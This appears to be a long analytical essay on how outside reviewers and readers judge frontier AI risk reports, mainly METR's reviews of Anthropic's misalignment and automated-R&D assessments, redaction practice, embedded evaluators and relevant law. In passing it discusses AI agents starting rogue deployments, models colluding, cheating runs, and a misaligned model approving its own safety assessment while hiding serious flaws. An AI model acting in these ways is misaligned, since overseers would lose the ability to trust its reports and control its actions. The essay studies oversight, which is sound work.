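
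The rating for Claim 3 affects how readers should interpret the rating for Claim 2. Claim 2 was that the alignment assessment had found no evidence of dangerous goals, and METR agreed with it and rated its information and reasoning "Sufficient". But finding no evidence is reassuring only if the assessment would probably have found dangerous goals that existed, which is roughly what Claim 3 asserts. If Claim 3 is uncertain, Claim 2 can be true but reveal little about the model. The table does not show this connection, so someone could read "Agree" beside Claim 2 as an endorsement of the alignment evidence.

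METR nevertheless agreed that the overall risk from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". The reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case, by contrast, declined to assess overall confidence while important doubts remained. METR was willing to make an overall assessment partly because it had other evidence. Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, and METR wrote that it would have been less confident otherwise.

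### A best guess that the risk is low

In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues at METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk from misalignment in its July models was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

These statements are compatible because a misaligned model causes a catastrophe only if it is also capable enough. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and relied less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reviewer sees a 30% chance that a model is seriously misaligned and a 0.2% chance that it would cause a catastrophe if it were. The overall chance is 30% × 0.2%, or 0.06%. If a more capable successor had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if misaligned, the overall chance would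 be 3%, even though the evidence about misalignment had not changed.

METR's reason for agreeing with the "low" rating suggests that the rating may not hold for the next model, which a reader who knows only that METR agreed could miss. The reviewers were also not confident that the methods behind the report would detect a higher risk. Anthropic might therefore have produced much the same report if the risk had been higher, so by the likelihood-ratio test the report's conclusion is weak evidence of safety.

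The reviewers had also seen examples that the public version left out, and these made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers can use this remark to lower their confidence in the monitoring, even without the details.

The reviewers' limited access weakens both their objections and their agreement. They describe the review as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. For the March reviews, METR asked more than two dozen questions and dropped or downgraded some objections after hearing the answers. Some gaps identified in the October 2026 review may have existed only in the report, and Anthropic might have been able to fill them. Reviewers who depend on one document from the developer can also miss problems that the developer overlooked.

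### Low risk and a crossed threshold

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) opens its summary by agreeing that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. In the same sentence, METR disagreed on another point, calling it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". METR had much better access this time, including a private version of the report and extensive internal data.

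A developer sets an early warning threshold so that a model will cross it before the danger becomes serious. A model can therefore cross the threshold while the risk is still low, and a developer that does not recognise the crossing may prepare too late for the next model.

METR's 2025 definitions would work badly for this kind of disagreement. Reviewers using them grade an issue by its effect on the key conclusion, which here is that the risk is low, so they might grade a missed threshold as only "significant". For a board, it could be the most important finding in the review, because developers use such thresholds to decide when to take further precautions. A reviewer could avoid the problem by grading each issue twice, for its effect on the estimate of risk and for its effect on the decision.

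"Plausible" is also vague, because it could mean that all the reviewers thought the chance was about even, or that some were nearly certain and others doubtful. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions internal disagreement at METR when describing the accompanying study of how fast Anthropic's development had accelerated. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, was more definite than the review. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as writing that, from her reading of the study and Anthropic's policy, the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already. She was writing in November about the situation then, and METR's sentence is about July, so the two statements may not conflict. If reviewers do disagree on whether a developer has crossed a threshold, they could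 report how many think it has and why.

### Critics inside the company

A developer's own staff can also publish reservations. Bowman and colleagues released their 2025 pilot report with two reviews, one by METR and an internal one by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger. The internal review came from Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's alignment work.

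Internal reviewers know whom to ask and may notice when a report omits an awkward result. But their criticism could delay their own employer's plans, and they may share their colleagues' assumptions. Publishing the review under their own names gives them some reason to be frank, because other researchers can later judge whether they missed something obvious.

Anthropic gave METR a draft of the internal review soon after METR began its own work in 2025, and did the same for the report on Opus 4.6. This probably helped METR find problems faster, but it also means that an objection raised in both reviews doesn't count as two independent discoveries. The members of the team that reviewed DeepMind's case wrote down their doubts separately before comparing them. An outside reviewer could likewise write down its doubts before reading the internal review, and then state which objections it had found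 on its own.

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic also included a review by Claude, its own AI model, of the misalignment assessment. The review comes directly after the overall risk rating, where readers are less likely to overlook it than in a separate document.

Claude's approval of the assessment is barely evidence of safety, because the assessment is about Claude models. A well-behaved model might approve of a sound assessment, but a misaligned model would have a reason to approve of any assessment that called it safe. Specific criticism is more useful, because a person can check a gap in the argument no matter who pointed it out. Still, the gaps Claude identified may not be the worst ones, since a misaligned model could mention small flaws and leave out a serious one.

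In March, METR recommended that Anthropic use several different language models for important reviews, such as scanning training environments for bad incentives, ideally with people checking the results. METR wanted to reduce the risk that models collude or that a single model misses something. The advice applies at least as strongly when a model reviews an assessment of models from its own family.

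### Whether agreement drowns out the reservations

A company can quote "METR agrees that the risk is very low" and leave out the rest of the review. Critics might therefore object that the final verdict keeps readers from noticing the reservations, however carefully the reviewers grade them. METR's ratings for Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 give this objection some support.

| | October 2025 (Opus 4) | March 2026 (Opus 4.6, February version) |
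|---|---|---|
| Claims rated | 16 | 15 |
| Claims with significant issues in the reasoning | 3 | 8 |
| Claims with significant issues in the information | 3 | 0 |
| "Agree" | 14 | 9 |
| "Mostly agree" or "Uncertain" | 2 | 6 |
| Risk rating that METR accepted | Very low | Very low but not negligible |

The number of claims with significant issues in their reasoning more than doubled, but Anthropic had called the risk "not fully negligible" in 2025 too, so METR accepted essentially the same risk rating both times. Someone who read only the verdicts would have missed the change. The comparison doesn't prove that Anthropic's reasoning got worse, because the claims differed and METR may have become stricter.

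A verdict can also fail to distinguish between similar levels of risk. In its 2025 review, METR agreed in the summary that the risk was "low" and in the main text that it was "very low". The inconsistency probably seemed harmless at the time, but by August 2026 Anthropic was treating the two as different ratings.

Commentators and journalists don't always put the agreement first. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz gave METR's October 2026 review the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". The heading puts the criticism first, but "affirms" is too strong for a best guess, and the heading omits that the conclusion depends on limited capabilities. In November, Scripps News began its story with the finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, rather than with the reassuring verdict.

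Reviewers who know more than their readers should also say what they believe. Without a verdict, a reader who saw eight significant issues might think that METR considered Opus 4.6 dangerous, which it did not.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. If they investigate a company and publish only a high-level judgement, outsiders can hardly tell whether the investigation was any good, and companies can more easily get away with choosing friendly evaluators. She also thinks that AI companies' safety claims are mostly too imprecise to verify, and would rather have investigators produce new evidence than check claims in a structured safety case. On that view, METR's list of misbehaviour is more valuable than its ratings, because a reader who finds 19 cheating runs more alarming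 than METR did can reach a different conclusion.

Most board members will not reanalyse the evidence, however, so they also need a verdict that is hard to separate from its reasons. METR moved in this direction in November 2026 by putting its agreement and its main reservation in the same sentence. An outside reviewer of Model A could go further, again with invented details:

> We think it very unlikely (0–10%) that anyone will use Model A in a seriously damaging attack within twelve months, but the developer's argument does not establish this. Our main objection is to C4, because doubt D3 is still open. We grade this issue as significant, but would grade it as critical without the account monitoring, which caught 46 of the 50 attacks we staged. One of our three reviewers considers it critical even with the monitoring. Our agreement does not cover a more capable model or any customer whose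 account the developer does not monitor.

The board now knows that the reviewers reached the developer's conclusion through different reasoning. It could make the monitoring a condition of release and ask the dissenting reviewer about the four attacks that got through.

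## What is withheld and what readers must take on trust

The reviewers of Model A reported that the account monitoring caught 46 of the 50 attacks they staged. The developer cut the details of the other four from the published review because they would help real attackers avoid detection. A board member can ask how those four got through, but a hospital manager who wants to know whether criminals could use Model A against her network has only the published review.

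A reader can still check part of the claim. With four misses in 50 staged attacks, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 19%, assuming the staged attacks resemble real ones. If the developer had also withheld the numbers and reported only that "the monitoring caught nearly all staged attacks", the reader would have to take the reviewers' word for it.

How much a reader should trust reviewers who endorse a developer's monitoring depends on how likely they would be to write the same endorsement if the monitoring were poor. Suppose they would write it 90% of the time if the monitoring were good and 30% if it were poor, perhaps because the developer could block anything harsher. The likelihood ratio is then 3. If nobody could block the review and the 30% fell to 10%, the ratio would be 9. A reader therefore needs to know what the reviewers saw, who had power over the text and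 what the reviewers stood to lose.

### What a redaction statement can cover

A redaction statement explains what was removed from the public version, why, and whether the missing material matters to the conclusion. It can also name anyone who could have blocked publication and identify any conclusions that changed after the company read a draft.

In reply to a comment on LessWrong, Lucas Sato of METR listed what the published version of METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 left out: details and exact wording from the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI. He added that none of this had affected METR's conclusions or tone. The list is useful because readers can judge for themselves whether the omissions matter, and those who think the exact wording of a company's assurances is important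 know that it is missing.

The developer of Model A could write this, with invented details:

> We removed the settings of our account monitoring and the transcripts of the four staged attacks that it missed from the public version. Either would help attackers avoid detection. The transcripts matter to our conclusion, because without them a reader cannot judge how easily someone could repeat the attacks. The outside reviewers read both the settings and the transcripts. We could make them cut security details from their review, but we could not block the review. After reading their draft, we asked them to change "easy to repeat" to "possible to repeat", and they agreed.

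A company would most like to leave out the last sentence. The hospital manager learns from it that the reviewers' first impression was worse than the one they published, and she can ask them why they changed it.

A document with no marked redactions can still withhold a lot. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) noted that Anthropic's February report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. But the February report relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had only summarised, including internal tests, a staff survey and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the underlying material out. A redaction statement should therefore cover evidence that was never in the document as well as passages deleted from it.

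### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assessed whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring.

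Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning, along with information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

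METR states near the top that, except where the text notes otherwise, the companies' redactions removed nothing "important to our conclusions". It explains further down that it mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgement. It did not mark where the companies had removed "a number of interesting pieces of color" that supported its main claims. The statement therefore means that METR's conclusions did not depend on hidden evidence, but readers still have less support for those conclusions than METR had.

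METR also gave each company a "silent exit" option. Until a company had approved some non-public information for the report, it could leave the pilot for any reason without METR telling the public. The report names four companies, but readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth took part and left. The option also gave companies some bargaining power over redactions, since METR would have lost a participant if one left.

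If companies can leave a review without readers being told, readers can infer less from the absence of bad news. Suppose ten companies have a serious problem and a reviewer finds it at eight of them. If all ten stay, two escape criticism. If half of the eight leave when they learn of the finding, six escape. Nothing in METR's report suggests that this happened, but readers cannot rule it out from the report. A future agreement could at least let the reviewer publish how many companies left.

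METR says it sometimes left out an unflattering claim about a company because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its core assessment. This would be ordinary editing if METR applied the same test to flattering claims, but it does not say whether it did. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. The lack of criticism of a particular company is therefore only weak evidence in its favour.

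METR says it made some of these choices, including the silent exit and a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions, because it needs good working relationships with the companies. It stands by its conclusions and wants later assessments to have clearer standards for what a company must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

### The November 2026 acceleration assessment

METR had deeper access for its November assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, but it could publish less of what it found. It sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, from which Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In return, METR was free to publish its high-level conclusions, and to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the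 evidence we found most informative".

METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's main index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Outsiders can test the public models, but Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at those could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the graph includes unreleased models, and readers must rely on Anthropic's internal scores for those.

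Readers have even less evidence for judging METR's conclusion about bottlenecks, the possible shortages of computing power, data or new ideas that could slow progress. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next twelve months. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion, and METR was not confident in it because its understanding had changed several times as more detailed information arrived. The conclusion matters because it bears on whether development could speed up further, but readers can do little except decide how far to trust METR.

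Anthropic also withheld a few pieces of information from METR because it considered them too sensitive, and the roughly 15 staff interviews excluded some topics.

The opening of METR's report, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, contains an unusually full redaction statement. METR points readers to a table of the key evidence that it could and could not discuss. It adds that this table or a note elsewhere covers every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the withheld information. Such a table helps readers see which conclusions rest on evidence they cannot inspect, whereas a general warning that "some evidence is confidential" would cast the same doubt on all of them.

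METR also concedes that its report does not achieve transparency about the evidence, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit it together. This ambiguity matters more than the number of redacted pages, because a different reviewer might have reached another conclusion from the same evidence. Readers would lose little by not seeing evidence that any competent reviewer would interpret the same way.

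METR reports that its team still had considerable uncertainty and disagreement after seeing the internal evidence, but that most of the staff on the project thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Mother Jones counts four METR researchers who spent time at Anthropic, so "most" might mean three of the four, though others may have worked on the project too. Readers would learn more from each person's estimate, but METR may not have been free to publish those. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the redactions limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates.

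ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the redactions. He accepted that they make it harder for others to check METR's work. But he argued that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially damaging and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about.

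The safety argument for redaction is strong for a technique that a rival could copy, but weaker for evidence that shows only how large the speedup is. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to redact, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Both reasons would often favour cutting the same passage, so a reader cannot tell which one explains a particular cut. METR's table could have given a reason for each redaction, or at least for each group of them.

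The missing evidence became more of a problem when OpenAI published its own research later in November. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI released richer data and found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a metric similar to METR's. AI may have accelerated Anthropic's work more than OpenAI's, or the two studies may have measured or interpreted progress differently. Outsiders could investigate this if they had comparable data from both companies.

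Even so, METR told readers something they could not have learned from Anthropic's published documents. It read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Readers have to take this conclusion on trust too, but a reviewer who wanted to please Anthropic would have been unlikely to write it.

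Someone with legal powers could check more than readers can. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and he thinks Congress should ask for the full METR report.

### Publication rights of embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators work inside a company for months and see far more than a reviewer who receives a finished report. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify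 it.

OpenAI announced its own arrangement in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares the arrangement's terms with the three tiers described in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

| Arrangement | Evaluators | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | One narrow topic | Only with Anthropic's approval |
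| Anthropic, second tier | None named | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Anthropic, third tier | METR | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | An agreed scope for each | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

The right of approval in the first tier has much the same effect as a silent exit. If SecureBio's review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August report never appears, readers will not know whether SecureBio is still working on it or Anthropic disliked the result and withheld approval.

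METR's terms are better than those for its November report, which came from a separate, earlier agreement. Anthropic can now require redactions only in "narrow, predefined categories", according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the hidden information. How much this helps depends on the categories. Anthropic gives computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive subjects, and a category covering both could still let it remove much of the evidence about acceleration.

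Confidentiality also means fewer people within METR can check the work. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. At Anthropic, even METR staff who collaborate with the company on other projects cannot see the work of the six-person embedded team. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it makes a sceptical colleague less likely to catch the team's mistakes before publication.

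The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews matter because an employee might not contradict a manager who is in the room. Timely publication could conflict with OpenAI's right to request delays, depending on how long the delays last and whether an assessor can refuse them. A reader who knows the terms can judge how free the evaluator was without seeing the company's secrets.

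### Conflicts of interest

METR relies on donations. METR states on its website that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It does use "significant free tokens" (free use of the companies' models) for evaluations, research and engineering. It also promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it has not removed.

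The November report discloses that one co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its policy to require anyone in that position to withdraw from the work. The report also discloses that no METR employee owned shares in Anthropic at the time. In May, METR had acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies.

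A researcher who declined a job offer still had a possible employer to please until then. Readers would want to know how long that lasted and which parts of the report the researcher wrote. The new rule works better than disclosure because it takes the researcher off the project, so readers no longer have to guess how the offer affected the report.

Mother Jones describes critics who question whether METR can serve as a check on Anthropic when it depends on Anthropic's cooperation. A reader commenting below METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report raised a similar concern, writing that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but a bank cannot choose its examiner, whereas METR has access only because Anthropic allows it.

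A METR employee replied to Mother Jones that the organisation thinks it is "extremely important to minimize pressures" from professional, material or social connections to AI companies. He said that, for this reason, METR takes no money from these companies and tries to be open about the terms of its investigations.

This answers the suspicion that Anthropic pays for favourable reviews, but the critics are mainly concerned about access, which METR could lose without losing any funding. METR's account of its high bar for contesting redactions shows that this concern has affected its work. However, METR published an unwelcome finding about Anthropic's August report shortly before the planned share sale, and told readers plainly how much Anthropic had removed. The critics have a good case that the arrangement gives METR a reason to be lenient, but much less evidence that it has made METR's conclusions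 wrong.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. The summaries must include the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe the "character and justification" of the redaction, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

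The law does not require the developer to say whether the redacted material affects its conclusion. The redaction rule also covers only documents a developer publishes to comply with the law, so it would not normally apply to Anthropic's cuts to a METR report.

SB 53 does not impose a general requirement on developers to state uncertainty or justify their conclusions step by step. It does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that hid a failed test might break this rule, but a violation would be hard to prove if a developer only called its risk "low" without defining the word.

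Developers who sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must give more of their reasoning, and can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, the developer of a model with systemic risk, meaning one of the most capable models, sends a report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises such models. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe the safety margins, and set out the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The developer of Model A would probably have to include doubt D3 there.

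The Code also requires developers to explain their uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. Developers publish a summary only if, and only to the extent that, it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine their safeguards, and the Code does not require them to tell readers what they removed.

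If both sets of rules applied to Model A, the AI Office could examine why the developer thought its monitoring was good enough. The hospital manager could learn from the Californian document that the developer had withheld details of its monitoring, and why. Neither set of rules would require the developer to tell her that the four missed attacks mattered to its conclusion.

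## How readers judge safety arguments and stated reservations

The hospital manager has to rely on people who can read the full safety case for Model A. Researchers have rarely tested how well such people judge safety cases, and no published experiment appears to have tested readers of an AI safety case. The direct evidence comes from older safety engineering, and much of it describes what readers do rather than how often they are right.

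### What practitioners rely on

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* reports interviews with 19 people who had written, reviewed or audited assurance cases for real systems. Three computer scientists at the University of Victoria in Canada recruited the participants through their own professional networks and asked each one a fixed list of questions by video call. The participants had worked on assurance for an average of 16 years, in industries that included cars, defence, rail and nuclear power.

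All 19 participants had used review by colleagues or independent reviewers to gain confidence in a safety case. Twelve had used defeaters and nine had used checklists. Only two had applied quantitative methods to a real system, while thirteen knew of such methods but had never done so. One participant imagined telling a regulator that the team was 86% confident its system wouldn't harm anyone, and expected the regulator to ask how they had proved it.

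"Review" covered very different kinds of work. Five participants described going through the argument step by step to check whether the premises support each conclusion. They usually contrasted this with lighter reviews of spelling or notation. A board told that a case "passed independent review" therefore doesn't know whether anyone tested the reasoning.

Some participants had doubts about review. One said that the industry places more trust in it "than I'm comfortable with". Another described a company that had produced a safety case for each release of its product and then, for the first time, searched systematically for doubts. It found about 25 problems that nobody had noticed before, about 12 of them hard to fix. This is one person's recollection and doesn't show how dangerous the problems were, but it suggests that ordinary review had missed a lot.

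Fourteen participants had used the results of these checks to communicate with decision-makers and others, but only six had used them to support a decision to deploy. Some worried that leaving resolved defeaters in the finished case would invite unfair criticism from readers who did not know the technique. Nobody appears to have tested whether this happens by giving readers the same case with and without the defeaters.

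Seventeen of the 19 participants said that assessing confidence had helped their projects. This is weak evidence that their judgements were accurate, because a reviewer who misses a flaw may never find out unless there is an accident. The researchers also warn that such a small sample, drawn from their own contacts, may not represent the profession.

### Two reviewers, three safety cases

*Formalism in Safety Cases* proposes a thought experiment in which someone slightly alters a sound safety case, making it unsound. The question is how confident anyone can be that a human reviewer would notice. Researchers could run this experiment and report how many planted flaws reviewers catch, but there seems to be no published result of that kind.

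The closest substitute is a comparison by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. Two members of the team separately read three real safety cases and marked all the reasoning they thought was faulty, then met and agreed on a final list. The cases covered a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly closer together vertically, the safety of European airspace as a whole, and a store for radioactive waste in Swiss clay. The overlap in the table follows from the published totals.

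| Safety case | Material read | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Marked by both | Final list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation | 9 pages of diagrams | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Whole airspace | 2 pages of diagrams | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Waste store | 22 pages of text | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Fifteen of the 29 entries for vertical separation were instances of the same faulty inference. Reviewer B marked it every time, while Reviewer A marked the first few instances and ignored the rest. If the repeated inference counts as one flaw, the two reviewers found 15 different flaws between them, and it was the only one they both noticed. Each also marked two passages as ambiguous or misleading, but they chose different passages.

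In one part of that case, the diagram shows four boxes as support for the claim that there is enough direct evidence that the training designed for flight crews is valid. Only one is relevant to the claim. The other three are statements that parts of the training programme have been specified, which doesn't make the design a good one. A board member who glanced at the diagram would see all four as support for the claim.

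The overlap between reviewers also gives a rough idea of how many flaws both of them missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population from two separate rounds of trapping:

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both

For the whole airspace, the estimate is 10 × 8 ÷ 4, or 20 flaws, of which the reviewers found 14. The estimate assumes that the reviewers find flaws independently. If some flaws are hard for everyone to see, the true number is probably higher. The figure is also very imprecise because the overlap is only four flaws. Still, a review team whose members write down their doubts separately, as the reviewers of DeepMind's case did, could publish the overlap with almost no extra work to give readers some idea of how much the team may have missed.

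Greenwell and his colleagues set out to collect fallacies, not to measure reviewers, and nobody had a list of the true flaws to compare theirs with.

 

Reviewers can also mistake sound reasoning for a flaw. Reviewer A raised three objections to the waste store's safety argument, and discussion showed that one of them was mistaken. Reviewer A had more training in logic and found a greater variety of flaws, and Greenwell and colleagues suggest that the training may explain the difference.

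### Whether readers agree with themselves

A reader may also judge the same argument differently on another occasion. Graydon and Holloway describe an experiment by Cyra and Górski in which 31 master's students were told how strong the premises of each argument step were, then rated their confidence in its conclusion on a five-point scale. They later rated the same conclusion again with the same premises. The two ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points, depending on the kind of argument.

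If professional reviewers are as inconsistent as the students, a change of one grade between two reviews could be noise. But students may be less consistent than experienced assessors. Graydon and Holloway also point out that people who agree could all be wrong.

Reviewers might find more faults if they are told which kinds to look for. In experiments on software requirements, reviewers with a checklist caught no more faults than reviewers with no set method, but reviewers who looked for specific kinds of fault caught more. Meetings did not increase the number of faults found, because the groups lost about as many as they added. Requirements are simpler to check than safety arguments, but the checklist result is a reason to question whether the nine practitioners' checklists help.

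### Prose, tables and diagrams

Seventeen of the 19 practitioners had used structured notations such as GSN. For readers who find diagrams difficult, Heavner and Holloway (2017), in *Assurance Arguments for the Non-graphically-inclined*, offer a prose format and a table format. They cite research in which readers new to a subject did better with fully explicit text, while knowledgeable readers learned more when they had to fill in some steps themselves. They also advise stating each assumption only once, because repetition may make an assessor more confident than the system warrants. They did not test the two formats against each other or against diagrams.

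Experiments on related documents give mixed results. *Model comprehension for security risk assessment* describes a test of 61 professionals who read security risk assessments as tables, diagrams with text labels, or diagrams made of icons. Those who read tables had the highest recall (the share of the correct answers that they found) and precision (the share of their answers that were correct). Labels made the diagrams easier to understand. *An Empirical Study on the Comprehensibility of Graphical Security Risk Models* (Volden-Freberg and Erdogan, 2019) compared graphical and textual notes about risk on the same type of diagram. Readers understood both equally well but spent 23% less time on each task with graphical notes.

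*Analysing the use of graphs to represent the results of Systematic Reviews* (2021) reports a smaller test, in which 24 people answered questions about research findings.

| Format (eight readers each) | Average score | Average time reported |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs | 93.3% | 9 min 15 s |
| Tables | 89.4% | 31 min 56 s |
| Graphs and tables | 86.5% | 17 min 25 s |

The scores are out of 13, so the best and worst formats differ by less than one question. Readers of graphs were much faster, but each group had only eight people, so a few slow readers could account for part of the difference in speed.

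These tasks mostly required readers to find or understand information, much like looking up a reviewer's rating for C4. None required readers to decide whether an argument was sound. A table could therefore be the best way to show which claims a reviewer doubts but a poor way to show that one doubtful claim undermines another.

### Readers of AI documentation

Researchers studying AI documentation have mostly asked whether people like a format. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) compared a short card on the risks and benefits of an AI system with a full report. The 235 participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public. On a standard usability scale, developers gave the card 67 and the report 59. Participants found the card clear and quick to understand, but some thought it too simple for complex decisions. Deciding whether to approve the release of a powerful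 model is a complex decision of this kind.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) presents the same test results in two ways. Researchers can see which details of the method are missing, while other readers get a plain sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." People interviewed about the cards were generally positive, and one called the time saved "huge". The interviews don't establish whether readers who see that sentence trust the score less.

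*RiskRAG* (2025) comes closer to measuring an effect on decisions. Across several studies involving 181 AI developers, designers and media professionals, it compared fuller risk reports with the risk sections of existing model cards, the short documents that accompany many AI models. The fuller reports led to more cautious and deliberate choices of model. More cautious choices are not necessarily more accurate, because a format that made readers reject safe and dangerous models equally often would also look cautious.

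*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends randomised trials of the diagrams that executives see, but does not include one. By its standard, a decision-maker should be able to understand the main message and key figures from the diagrams alone, and reach an informed decision.

No one appears to have systematically counted how often news reports about AI safety documents keep the caveats, either. The coverage of Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" shows only that journalists can explain the same rating in several ways.

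### Reservations in audit reports

Financial auditors have long had to express agreement and reservations in the same document. In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts the accounts except for a named problem. A critical audit matter is a milder warning that identifies an area requiring especially difficult judgement, such as the value of assets that nobody trades, while still accepting the accounts as a whole. This resembles a METR review that agrees with a conclusion but lists significant issues.

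Christensen, Glover and Wolfe (2014) tested the milder kind of reservation, a critical audit matter paragraph, in *Do Critical Audit Matter Paragraphs in the Audit Report Change Nonprofessional Investors' Decision to Invest?* Investors who read the paragraph were more likely to change their decision than investors who read a standard audit report. The paragraph also had more effect than the same information in the company's footnotes. The effect was smaller when the auditor also explained how the matter had been resolved.

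If boards behave similarly, a doubt about C4 would influence them more if it appeared in the outside review than in the developer's own safety case. But the experiment measured whether investors reacted, not whether they reacted by the right amount. Investors also lose little by avoiding a doubtful company, since they can buy other shares, whereas a board gives up a lot by delaying its company's main product.

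Warnings can also protect the person who gives them. *Risk Disclosure Preceding Negative Outcomes* (Brasel, Doxey and colleagues, 2016) found that, in some conditions, mock jurors held auditors less responsible for a misstatement they had missed if the audit report had flagged the area beforehand. An AI developer could likewise list many doubts partly so that it can later say it warned everyone. Requiring a named person to accept each doubt, with reasons, makes that harder.

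### Limitations in science news

*Scientific Uncertainty in News Coverage of Cancer Research* (Jensen, 2008) found, in a study of 601 people, that readers trusted both scientists and journalists more when news reports included the limitations of the research and attributed them to the scientists who had done it. This is encouraging for developers who disclose their own doubts, but readers may trust a company with a product to sell less.

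Journalists also depend heavily on what an institution tells them. *The Association Between Exaggeration in Health Related Science News and Academic Press Releases* (Sumner et al., 2014) compares British university press releases on health research with the resulting news stories. When a press release exaggerated the advice that followed from a study, 58% of the news stories did too, compared with 17% when it did not. The comparison was observational, so it can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. A developer that wants the public to hear about an open doubt should still put it in the announcement as well as the safety case.

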